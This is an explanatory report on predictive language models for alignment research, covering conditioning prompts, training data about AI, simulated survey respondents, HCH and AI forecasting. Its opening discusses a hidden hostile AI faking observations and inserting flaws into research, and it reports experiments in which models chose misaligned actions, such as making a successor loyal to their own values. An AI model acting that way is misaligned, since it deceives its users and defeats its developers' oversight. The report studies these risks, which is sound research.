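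A description also can't rule out that a powerful hostile AI already exists in secret and can fake every observation in the prompt. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to such an AI existing, and a probability of 1 to it producing the observations the user asks for. If the chance that humans would produce them honestly is 1 in 1,000, the probability that they came from the hostile AI is about 9%. This rises to 99% if the chance of humans producing them is one in a million. Adding news reports to the prompt can't reduce the probability, because the AI could fake those too. The user therefore has to ask for something that humans are more likely to produce than such an AI is to exist, but may not know what probability the model assigns to either.

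The paper considers several ways of staying above this limit, each with its own weakness:

- **Many modest requests.** Users could split a research problem into parts and ask for each part separately. They could not feed one answer into the next request, because the improbabilities would multiply. If each request carries an independent risk *p* of a hostile author, they should also expect to meet one after about 1/*p* requests.
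- **Safer AI authors.** The description could say that every major developer builds AI by a particular safe method. This requires somebody to know such a method already.
- **Training data without AI writing.** A model that had never seen text by an AI might learn that its camera never shows any. A small amount of leftover AI text would contradict this lesson, and a hostile AI could still persuade a human to write for it.
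- **Training data from the past.** A model trained only on older text would give less weight to the existence of powerful AI, but it would also know less.
- **Less ambitious requests.** Users could make their descriptions gradually more demanding and stop when the answers stop improving, since any further demand adds risk without adding quality.

According to the paper, these precautions might let the approach match the best work that any conceivable group of humans could do. It probably wouldn't work beyond that level, where an AI would be the only plausible author. The argument shows clearly which way each precaution shifts the odds, but it doesn't establish that the odds are acceptable for any real model, because nobody has measured the relevant probabilities.

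The paper also discusses self-fulfilling predictions, covered in their own section below, and the worry described above that a model might treat its text as coming from a simulation. Additional observations are weak evidence against a simulation, because whoever controlled the simulation would also control the observations.

### Whether text about AI changes how models behave

If a model predicts that an AI wrote something, its idea of how AIs behave comes largely from what people have written about them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing has an effect by training four language models from scratch and varying only the material about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. One learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned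 from ordinary text plus computer-generated documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice of two actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own values. The supplements discussed only 2,671 of these scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

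| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios discussed in the supplements | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect. They also changed the answers to scenarios they didn't discuss, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, which didn't extend to the other scenarios.

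Some of these differences survived later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same training as assistants, then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with added good behaviour chose the misaligned action in 9% of the discussed scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with added bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one at this stage. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

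The results support the idea that a model's predictions about AI depend on how people write about AI. But the experiment tested fairly small models on choices between two written options, so it doesn't show that these models would insert flaws into a research paper. It also doesn't show that a model infers an AI author when a text is unusually good. The experiment filtered out text *about* AI, whereas the precaution in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is to filter out text *by* AI. Still, the results suggest an additional precaution. If users can't prevent a model from predicting an AI author, developers may be able to change what kind of AI it predicts.

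### Models trained only on the past

Telling a modern model to ignore what it has learned about later years is unreliable. If a prompt describes a nuclear war in 2020 and the model was trained on text from 2022, that text contains abundant evidence that no such war happened. The model may continue the story as fiction or treat the prompt as an attempt to deceive it. Leaving the later text out of training is a cleaner solution.

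In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Later knowledge was difficult to keep out because scanned books contain modern library stamps, catalogue entries and editors' notes, and a filter can miss some of them. The researchers mention another historical model, with a cut-off of 1930, that correctly names the US president in 1936. Training a historical model to answer questions can also introduce modern knowledge, because the example answers usually come from living people or modern models. For TypewriterLM, the researchers accepted an example answer only if its words came from an old source passage or from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

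To test whether the cut-off worked, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured the probability that each model assigned to an event's description and date. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-offs than to earlier ones, while Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary modern model, assigned similar probabilities to events across the whole period. This is what we would expect if the historical models lacked later knowledge, but modern vocabulary could produce part of the same pattern, since a model with a 1913 cut-off would assign a low probability to the word "television" in any sentence.

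Other researchers have trained models with more recent cut-offs, mostly for finance, where a model trained on text that reveals what happened to a share price can appear to have forecast it. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024, and reports that a similar test of surprise confirmed that each model's knowledge stops at its cut-off. *NoLBERT* (2025) restricts training to text from 1976 to 1995. It excludes older text because words change meaning. "Running a program" meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century, and a model trained on both periods may confuse the two.

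How much later knowledge distorts a result depends on the model and the task. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found only a modest effect on news-based forecasts of share returns, while *DatedGPT* found a statistically significant advantage for models whose training data covered the period they were forecasting. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) treat the accuracy of a model with a strict cut-off as a conservative lower bound, because it measures the predictive ability that remains without leaked knowledge.

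An early cut-off would help with predicting human research, because a model trained on nothing written after 1913 has no modern AI systems to imitate. But it also has very little text to learn from. TypewriterLM scored 36% on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible of four continuations, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 66%. The test's modern language may explain some of the difference, but a model this weak will not produce useful alignment research. A cut-off shortly before AI-written text became common would lose less knowledge and exclude fewer of the discussions about AI that the model might draw on.

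Historical models could also let researchers test the textbook problem without waiting until 2060 for a real textbook from that year. Researchers could ask a model with a cut-off of 1913 for a newspaper from 1925 and compare its answers with real newspapers from that year. The comparison would show whether the model extrapolates from the events it knows or writes what someone in 1913 might have imagined about the future.

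### Evidence and intervention

Treating a prompt as evidence about its source leads to a mistake when the model wrote part of the prompt, because the model's own words carry no new information about the world. The remedy is to treat those words as an intervention, usually written do(...). An intervention sets a variable from outside, so the variable's value is not evidence about what normally causes it.

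Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the difference with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. In these records the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the model sees that the expert has opened box 1, it correctly predicts the prize with certainty:

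P(prize | box 1) = 1.

Now the model has to imitate the expert. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, and suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this choice as if the expert had made it, it again predicts the prize with certainty. But the expert's choice depended on where the prize was, and the model's choice didn't. The correct calculation keeps the original probabilities for the two locations:

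P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

More records of the same kind would not correct the error, because the model already predicts the expert perfectly. Calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what. If somebody waited for the choice and then put the prize in the chosen box, certainty would be correct.

The mistake can build up over a series of choices. Ortega and colleagues describe a slot machine with five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best lever chooses it with a probability of 0.6 and each of the others with a probability of 0.1. Suppose that a model imitating this expert pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, its probability that lever 3 is the best falls from 0.2 to 0.08, as it should. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the probability first rises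 to 0.6 and then falls to 0.33 after the loss, which leaves the model more confident in lever 3 than it was at the start. In three example runs of twenty pulls, the model that made this mistake settled on the wrong lever twice, while the model that treated its pulls as interventions found the best lever every time.

A language model is in the same position whenever it generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of the prompt for the next one. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a certain paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author usually know who it is, so the model then treats Maxwell as the author. This is reasonable as a prediction of text, since documents tend to name the same author throughout, but a reader would be wrong to take the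 later sentences as confirmation of the guess.

This limits what anyone can learn from a predicted research report. Suppose the report says that an experiment succeeded. In the training data, such a sentence is usually evidence of success, because the researchers had done the experiment. The model did not run the experiment, so its sentence contains no information about the result beyond what the model could infer from its training data and the prompt. A proof or an argument in the same report could still be valuable, because readers can check it.

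Ortega and colleagues show how to remove the error if an expert is available during training. The model chooses an action, the expert reveals what they would have done, and training scores the model on the probability it gave to the expert's choice. A fixed collection of documents can't supply this correction because it doesn't record how the expert would have continued after the model's choice. But the error is small when the rest of the prompt shows what the expert knew.

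Conditioning on success creates another problem, even without hidden information. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A heart on the first turn wins half the time, whatever the player does afterwards, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, one in eight wins with three diamonds, and one in four starts with a heart and wins. A model that predicts these players' choices, given that they won, therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. It would do better to start with a diamond, because it would then continue with diamonds and win. It usually starts with a heart because most of the players it learned from who started with a diamond didn't choose two more.

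A user who asks for a successful research project could get a similarly cautious answer. The model may predict approaches that suit a typical researcher over those that need several good decisions in a row. A larger model trained on the same data would have the same problem, because the prediction is already correct.

Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining can solve the problem in finite games of this kind. The model plays, trains on the games it wins, and repeats the process. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1 to 2:1. They also tested retraining on small models that played noughts and crosses against a random opponent. When the model went first and aimed to win, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

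In another experiment, a model was trained on records of experts opening a padlock whose code they knew. The correct settings for the last five of the padlock's fifteen switches changed each time, so the model had to guess them, but it predicted that its guesses would work as the experts' choices had. Retraining the model on its own attempts reduced a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16% to 17%, because retraining gave it no information about the code.

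These are toy games, and Douglas and colleagues leave full-scale language models to later work. They expect reward training, in which a model also learns from its own outputs, to reduce both errors. But such training is a drawback for someone who wants a pure predictor, because the more a model learns from the results of its own choices, the less its answers describe what the people in its training data would have written.

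## Predicting what a person would write, answer or conclude

Users can ask a model about the people whose text it learns from. They might ask what a columnist will write next, how voters would answer a question about pensions, or what a laboratory's best scientist would conclude after working on a problem for ten years. A model answers all of these questions equally fluently, but they differ in whether anyone could ever collect evidence that would show the answer to be wrong.

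### What an author writes next

If the columnist is going to publish anyway, a prediction of her column can be checked against what she writes. A single column is weak evidence about a model's probabilities, since even a good predictor gives any particular text a tiny probability. Over thousands of columns, though, the logarithmic score separates good predictors from bad ones. Treutlein thinks a reasonable distribution exists even for a blog post that a given alignment researcher will write five years from now, though he doubts a model could learn it from training text alone.

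Predicting what an author would write takes a lot of information about the world beyond the author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives an example about Hubinger. Given that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. A model that also has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer that there was an earthquake, and it would then predict very different text.

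The column can also verify only predictions of what the author publishes. If she privately doubts her argument but never expresses the doubt, no training data can contain it, and even a perfect predictor of her columns will leave it out.

### How people answer a survey

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults and had an AI system interview each one by voice for about two hours. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on American attitudes, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated these tasks.

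In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each person and asked it to reproduce that person's answers to survey questions it had not seen them answer.

| Source of the predicted answer | Agreement with the person's own answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic details | 60.4% |
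| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model given the same, and trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People disagreed with their own earlier answers about a fifth of the time. The rate at which they agreed with themselves is a useful benchmark for a model's accuracy, but a model can be more accurate than this. If someone answers "yes" to a question with 90% probability each time, two of their answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while a model that always predicts "yes" is right 90% of the time.

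Reports of the study often quote an accuracy of 85%, which comes from an earlier version. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. Based on the figures in the table, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same measure.

The interviews helped partly because they covered similar topics to the survey. They stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They built "digital twins", models supplied with a real person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1 and random answers score 0.629, the twins scored 0.748. Models given only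 a person's demographics scored 0.746, and models given no information about the person scored 0.734. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20. The two teams used different models and measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that having a lot of information about a person helps mainly with questions closely related to that information.

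A model can also predict a population's average answers accurately without predicting how its members differ. Shuffling a perfect set of simulated answers among the respondents would leave every population average the same but remove the link to individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found a similar pattern in one of the 12 behavioural studies they reconstructed with digital twins. The twins reproduced the average effect of wording a choice differently, but gave almost no indication of who would respond above or below the average. In another study, the twins gave some indication of individual differences, but their average effect was in the wrong direction. Even under favourable assumptions, the most informative twins would let researchers reduce a study of 1,000 people only to about 933.

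Predictions for whole groups look better, though a simple baseline also does well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a specialised simulator with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. It measures error on opinion surveys as the share of simulated respondents who would have to change their answers to match the real distribution, which was about 6% for all three. On questions held back from the simulator's training, its error was 4.5%, compared with 5.6% for using the national figure.

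### Experiments, choices and known distortions

Researchers often care more about how answers change than about the answers themselves. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate representative samples under each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so it did not come only from published results in that data. An earlier working paper by the same team, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85.

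But GPT-4 overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. A researcher who planned a study using the doubled figure would recruit only about a quarter of the participants needed, because the required number is roughly proportional to one over the square of the effect. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the model typically exaggerated effects by a factor of 8.2 when it had only demographics and 4.9 when it had the interview and survey answers.

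Realistic answers do not protect against this. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested three small, older language models on data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The models' errors in predicting individual answers were only about 7% larger than those of regression models fitted to human data, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were twice as large. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic individual answers made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine comparisons. The language models also exaggerated the correlation between believing in climate change and doing something about it, which was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among simulated ones.

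Simulated people tend to be too typical in other ways. Given only demographics, the model in Park and colleagues' study produced answers with 70% of the real spread, and the simulated people's attitudes were about twice as strongly tied to their ideology as the participants' were. Adding the interviews and survey answers removed roughly half of most of these distortions. It did not reduce the distortion in the economic games, where the model chose more like a rational earnings-maximiser than the participants did. Whatever the prompt, the model predicted these choices no better than a guess that everyone would play the sample average.

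Training on records of behaviour can help more than describing a person in a prompt. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and their best model's predictions for unseen studies matched the human distributions 36% more closely. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1, on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. For people left out of its training, Centaur's average score corresponds to a probability of about 0.64 for the person's actual choice, compared with 0.56 for the original Llama and 0.57 for psychologists' specialised models.

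Centaur also did well on tasks unlike those in its training, including a set of logic problems. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. This objection matters less to someone who only wants to predict people's choices than to a psychologist, but it's hard to know where the predictions will fail without an account of why they work.

These results support using simulated respondents to try out questionnaires or choose which messages to test on people, but not using them in place of people. For confirmatory research, Wang and colleagues want researchers to check against a sample of real answers that the simulated ones reduce uncertainty.

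### What an expert would conclude after a day

Anyone who wants to know what an expert would conclude after a day's work can hire the expert and wait. The answer is still observable, but expensive. Collecting 10,000 such conclusions, far fewer than the millions of responses used above, would take 40 experts a working year of 250 days.

It is also hard to measure how much of the expert's conclusion was due to chance. A survey respondent can answer the same question again two weeks later, but an expert who has spent a day on a problem will remember the first answer. Published analyses are of limited help because they rarely record how long the author worked, which ideas they abandoned, or what they would have concluded if they had stopped earlier.

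A user can still check such predictions by hiring the expert to answer a few of the questions, chosen at random, after the model has answered them. A hundred checks would reveal gross errors, but not rare ones.

### Thinking for years, or with many copies

When a model predicts what a scientist would conclude after a decade of thought, spot checks come too late to be useful. The question also has no definite answer until somebody describes that decade, because her conclusion would depend on what she read, whom she talked to and how she changed.

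In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes a more exact substitute. A person, Hugh, answers questions with the help of a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considers it the best precisely specified model of a person's "enlightened judgment", though a problematic one.

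Suppose Hugh has a day to decide whether to sign a complicated contract. He might give ten copies of himself one narrower question each, such as what happens if a delivery is late. Each copy also has a day and can ask ten more questions. With three levels of copies below Hugh, the answer draws on 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 days of work, more than four working years, although nobody has worked for more than a day.

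Supporters hope that many copies of a person, each thinking briefly, can match one person thinking for a long time. This is plausible for work that divides into parts, like checking every clause of a contract. It's less plausible for a problem that requires absorbing a whole subject before seeing the right question, since a copy with only a day and a short message can't do that. Some critics see no reason to expect the two to be equivalent, and no one can run the full arrangement to find out.

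The definition also allows more than one answer in some cases. Suppose Hugh decides to repeat whatever the machine outputs. If it outputs "yes", he says "yes", so the machine has imitated him correctly. The same is true of "no", so both answers fit the definition. Limiting the number of levels fixes this, because the last copy of Hugh has no machine and must think for himself.

### Imitative amplification

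Imitative amplification is a way of approximating HCH with real models and real people:

1. A person answers questions alone, and developers train a model to predict those answers.
2. The person answers harder questions, consulting the model on parts of them.
3. Developers add the resulting answers to the training text and train a new model to predict them.
4. The person works with the new model, and the process repeats.

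This approach is attractive because each round has real data. People can observe what Hugh writes with the current model's help, but not what he would say with a thousand copies of himself. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that each level needs its own training, so no finite number of rounds reaches the full ideal. Christiano says that a system built this way will usually predict HCH less accurately than a direct prediction would, but that people can actually build it. He suspects that it would be less capable than the predictor inside it.

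Small errors can grow between rounds. Suppose an answer is right only if ten partial answers are all right, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right. The whole answer then has a 60% chance of being right. If the next model imitates these answers and the person again needs ten of them, the chance falls to 0.6%. Checking the parts can prevent this, so the method depends heavily on whether people can recognise a wrong answer more easily than they can produce a right one.

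Treutlein proposes using this process for alignment research. Researchers would ask a model to expand an outline, criticise a paper, summarise earlier work or draft a forum post, then train later models on the resulting research. Each prompt would resemble text the model was trained on. He expects this to be safer than asking for the textbook from the future described earlier, which relies much more on how the model generalises. But progress would come in small steps and may stall if the problem needs an insight unlike anything in the training data.

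He also worries that the research could drift. The training objective rewards matching existing text, whether or not that text was useful, so a slight bias towards unhelpful topics could persist from one round to the next. People can counter this by keeping only the work they value, but then their own biases accumulate. Suppose half of a model's drafts are sound and half merely persuasive, reviewers keep 50% of the sound drafts and 60% of the persuasive ones, and each new model learns only from the drafts they kept. Even if every model predicts its training text perfectly, the odds in favour of persuasive work grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, and after ten rounds 86% of the drafts are merely persuasive.

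### Ordering the models

Once models help write the text that later models learn from, a model may be predicting text that depends on what it, or a close copy of it, would say. More than one answer can then be correct, as with Hugh, who habitually repeats what the machine says.

Treutlein suggests sorting the models into numbered groups. Models in group 0 learn only from human text, and models in each later group learn only from text produced in lower-numbered groups. This makes the target unique. The human text exists before any model does, so no model's output can alter it. Once developers have trained and used group 0, the text for group 1 is fixed, and the same holds for each later group. No model has to predict text that depends on its own answer, even if the models in different groups are very similar.

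The scheme requires developers to know where their text came from. A web page from 2026 may contain sentences by several models, with no record of which ones, so it can't safely go into a low group. The historical collections described above would qualify for group 0, but they contain little useful for modern research. The ordering also prevents a model from learning from the newest work if its own group helped write it, so developers have to train a new group. The ordering doesn't stop research from drifting either, so the target may be unique but still bad.

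### Inheriting people's errors and aims

A faithful prediction of a person includes that person's mistakes. In one test of Centaur, the model replaced participants who had to guess other players' choices in economic games. It guessed human players' choices correctly 64% of the time but an artificial agent's only 35% of the time, mirroring the results of the original human participants. This makes Centaur a good model of human behaviour in this test, but a bad source for someone who wants to know what the artificial agent would do.

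A prediction of what someone would write also reproduces that person's aims. A predicted grant application will make its project look promising, because applicants want their projects to look that way, and a predicted statement from an expert with a financial interest will reflect that interest. Whether the goals of such simulated people could make the model itself dangerous is a separate question, discussed later with the safety properties.

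One reply is to choose the person carefully. Christiano's hope for HCH applies only to someone prudent and wise, though he notes that a more guarded person benefits less from the arrangement. Extra copies can correct hasty mistakes, but not a false belief that Hugh holds, since every copy holds it too. Consulting several people would help, as long as they don't share the false belief.

Another reply is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky has pointed out. Someone who writes "8051 = 83 × 97" may have started with the two factors and multiplied them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 8051 to predict what follows. Similarly, scientists learn an experiment's outcome by running it, but a model has to work it out from the description of the method. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting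 neuroscience results*, compared language models with 171 neuroscientists on this kind of prediction. The models were right 81.4% of the time and the neuroscientists 63.4%, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*.

Predicting human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, but users benefit from the extra ability only when the predicted text requires it. A model that can work out the result of an experiment will state it when predicting the paper's results section, because the authors knew the result. When the same model predicts what a mistaken expert would say before the experiment, its best answer is the expert's mistake, and a more capable model will reproduce it more exactly.

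## Predicting future events

A prediction of what an expert would write reproduces the expert's mistakes. A question about a future event has a firmer standard, because what happens determines the right answer, whatever anyone wrote beforehand. One example from Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts and build up track records, is whether Brent crude oil would top $140 a barrel before May 2022, which anyone could look up once that date arrived.

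### Writing a question that can be settled

A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the rules for declaring its outcome. They specify the event, the deadline, the source that settles the question and what happens in unclear cases. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured animal product for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, the two sides needed an arbiter because the bet did not define "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", which left it unclear who had won.

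The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simple example of a repair. Its *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) replaces "Will 2027 be especially hot?" with a question about whether NASA's GISTEMP data, a record of global surface temperatures, will rank 2027 as the warmest year. This supplies an event and a source, but some cases are still open. A fuller version might read:

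> Will 2027 have the highest annual global mean in NASA's GISTEMP table as of 31 January 2028? A tie for first place counts as "no". If NASA has published no figure for 2027 by that date, the question is void.

The date matters because NASA can revise earlier figures, and the rule about ties matters because the table rounds its numbers.

Making a question precise can also mean replacing the question somebody cares about with an easier one. Metaculus rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as ambiguous and prefers to ask what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The second question has a clear answer, but the score could fall a long way without any collapse. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* therefore covers whether a headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria beneath it. A forecaster's probability applies to the criteria,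 so a user who reads only the headline may misunderstand the forecast.

### The Brier score

Once a question resolves, the usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% therefore scores

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens,
(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

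A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(p − q), which is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

A calibrated forecaster who answers every question with either 90% or 10% can expect an average Brier score of 0.09. That score would be excellent for close elections and poor for events almost everyone can foresee, so averages from different sets of questions are not directly comparable.

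### Turning a language model into a forecaster

When a base model writes a percentage, it is only predicting what a person would write, so developers who want a useful forecast add several steps around the model and sometimes train it further.

A typical forecasting system starts by writing search queries, collecting news and discarding whatever is old or irrelevant. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, reports that removing search from the AIA Forecaster system multiplied its Brier score by 3.6 in a live test.

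The system then produces several estimates, often with models from different companies, and averages them. Suppose two estimates are 60% and 90%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while the squared error of their mean, 75%, is 0.0625. If the event does not happen, the two squared errors average 0.585, and that of the mean is 0.5625. Averaging the estimates reduces the squared error by 0.0225 in both cases, which is the variance of the two estimates. Averaging therefore helps most when the estimates differ, and it can't remove an error that all the models share. Some developers include xAI's Grok in their ensembles because its errors are less correlated with those of other models.

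Averaged forecasts tend to be too cautious, because each estimate may be based on evidence that the others missed. Many developers correct for this with Platt scaling, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one constant and adds another, both fitted to questions that have already resolved. With a multiplier of 1.5 and nothing added, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. In Metaculus's analysis, this kind of correction improved the bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016.

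Finally, developers can train the model on resolved questions and reward it for accurate probabilities. Foresight-32B, a model trained this way, scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions kept out of its training, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that was only prompted, scored 0.211. This training changes the prediction target because the reward depends on what happened, so a model gains nothing by imitating a forecaster who was wrong.

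### Training and testing on past questions

New questions can take months to resolve, so developers often use backtesting, in which they give a system only the information available at some past date and ask it what happened next. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out that developers can wipe a bot's memory and rerun it on the same question as often as they like, which is impossible with a human forecaster.

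Backtesting also has a safety advantage because the outcome is already fixed. The forecast can't change it, so a system gets no reward for steering events towards its prediction. This automatically satisfies the second condition for a well-specified target, that the answer does not shift what it predicts. Live forecasts may not satisfy this condition once people read them.

The advantage depends on keeping the system from finding out what happened after the chosen date. Otherwise, training rewards it for looking up the answer. The outcomes should also come from before anyone used the system, because a forecast published by an earlier version on the same question may have influenced the outcome.

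*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to test a forecaster on past events without leaking the outcomes. One problem is that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a backtest run in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If the backtest includes only questions with known answers, the forecaster can deduce that the answer is no, because a "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that this kind of reasoning revealed the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another. In a third, whose questions came from news articles, weak classifiers could correctly guess over 80% of the yes/no answers from shortcuts in the questions.

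Date-limited searches can also leak information about later events. A search for "Nihon Hidankyo", limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even a correctly dated page can leak information if the search engine ranks it highly because of later events. A search for "jan 6", limited to dates before 2020, returned prominent results about American politics, although people only came to associate the date strongly with politics after the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

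A model may know about events after its stated cut-off date. The date marks when the model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and later training may add more recent information. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as a safe limit.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't work well. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the study *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured a 52% gap in Brier score when models were told to pretend they didn't know. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably judge which of their beliefs date from before the cut-off. The paper's method instead breaks a model's reasoning into single claims, checks the date of each one and allows only verified claims into the final forecast. The paper reports low leakage with accuracy retained. However, the method checks only the stated reasoning, so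 knowledge of the outcome could still influence which claims the model makes.

These problems have already affected claims that AI matches human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system by Phan and colleagues that scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, while the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). The system beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, which the researchers did not apply to the crowd's forecasts. Without scaling, the system scored 0.0999. An informal test on different questions did not reproduce the result.

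A leaderboard can reward gambling even if the test data is perfectly sealed. Suppose twenty questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who bets everything on the same party is equally likely to score 0 or 1, for an expected score of 0.5. The gambler's score is twice as bad on average, but the gambler has an even chance of beating the honest forecaster. The Brier score is proper, meaning that honest probabilities give the best expected score, but they don't necessarily give the best chance of finishing first. A developer who keeps whichever model tops a leaderboard may therefore be selecting for overconfidence.

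### How accurate the systems are in 2026

Live tests avoid leakage by asking about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, one of the main live tests, is run by the Forecasting Research Institute and compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Half of its questions are about data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, and 0.081 for superforecasters.

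By July 2026, AI systems were nearly as accurate as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. Chance could easily produce differences with p-values this high, but a noisy comparison can also fail to detect a real difference.

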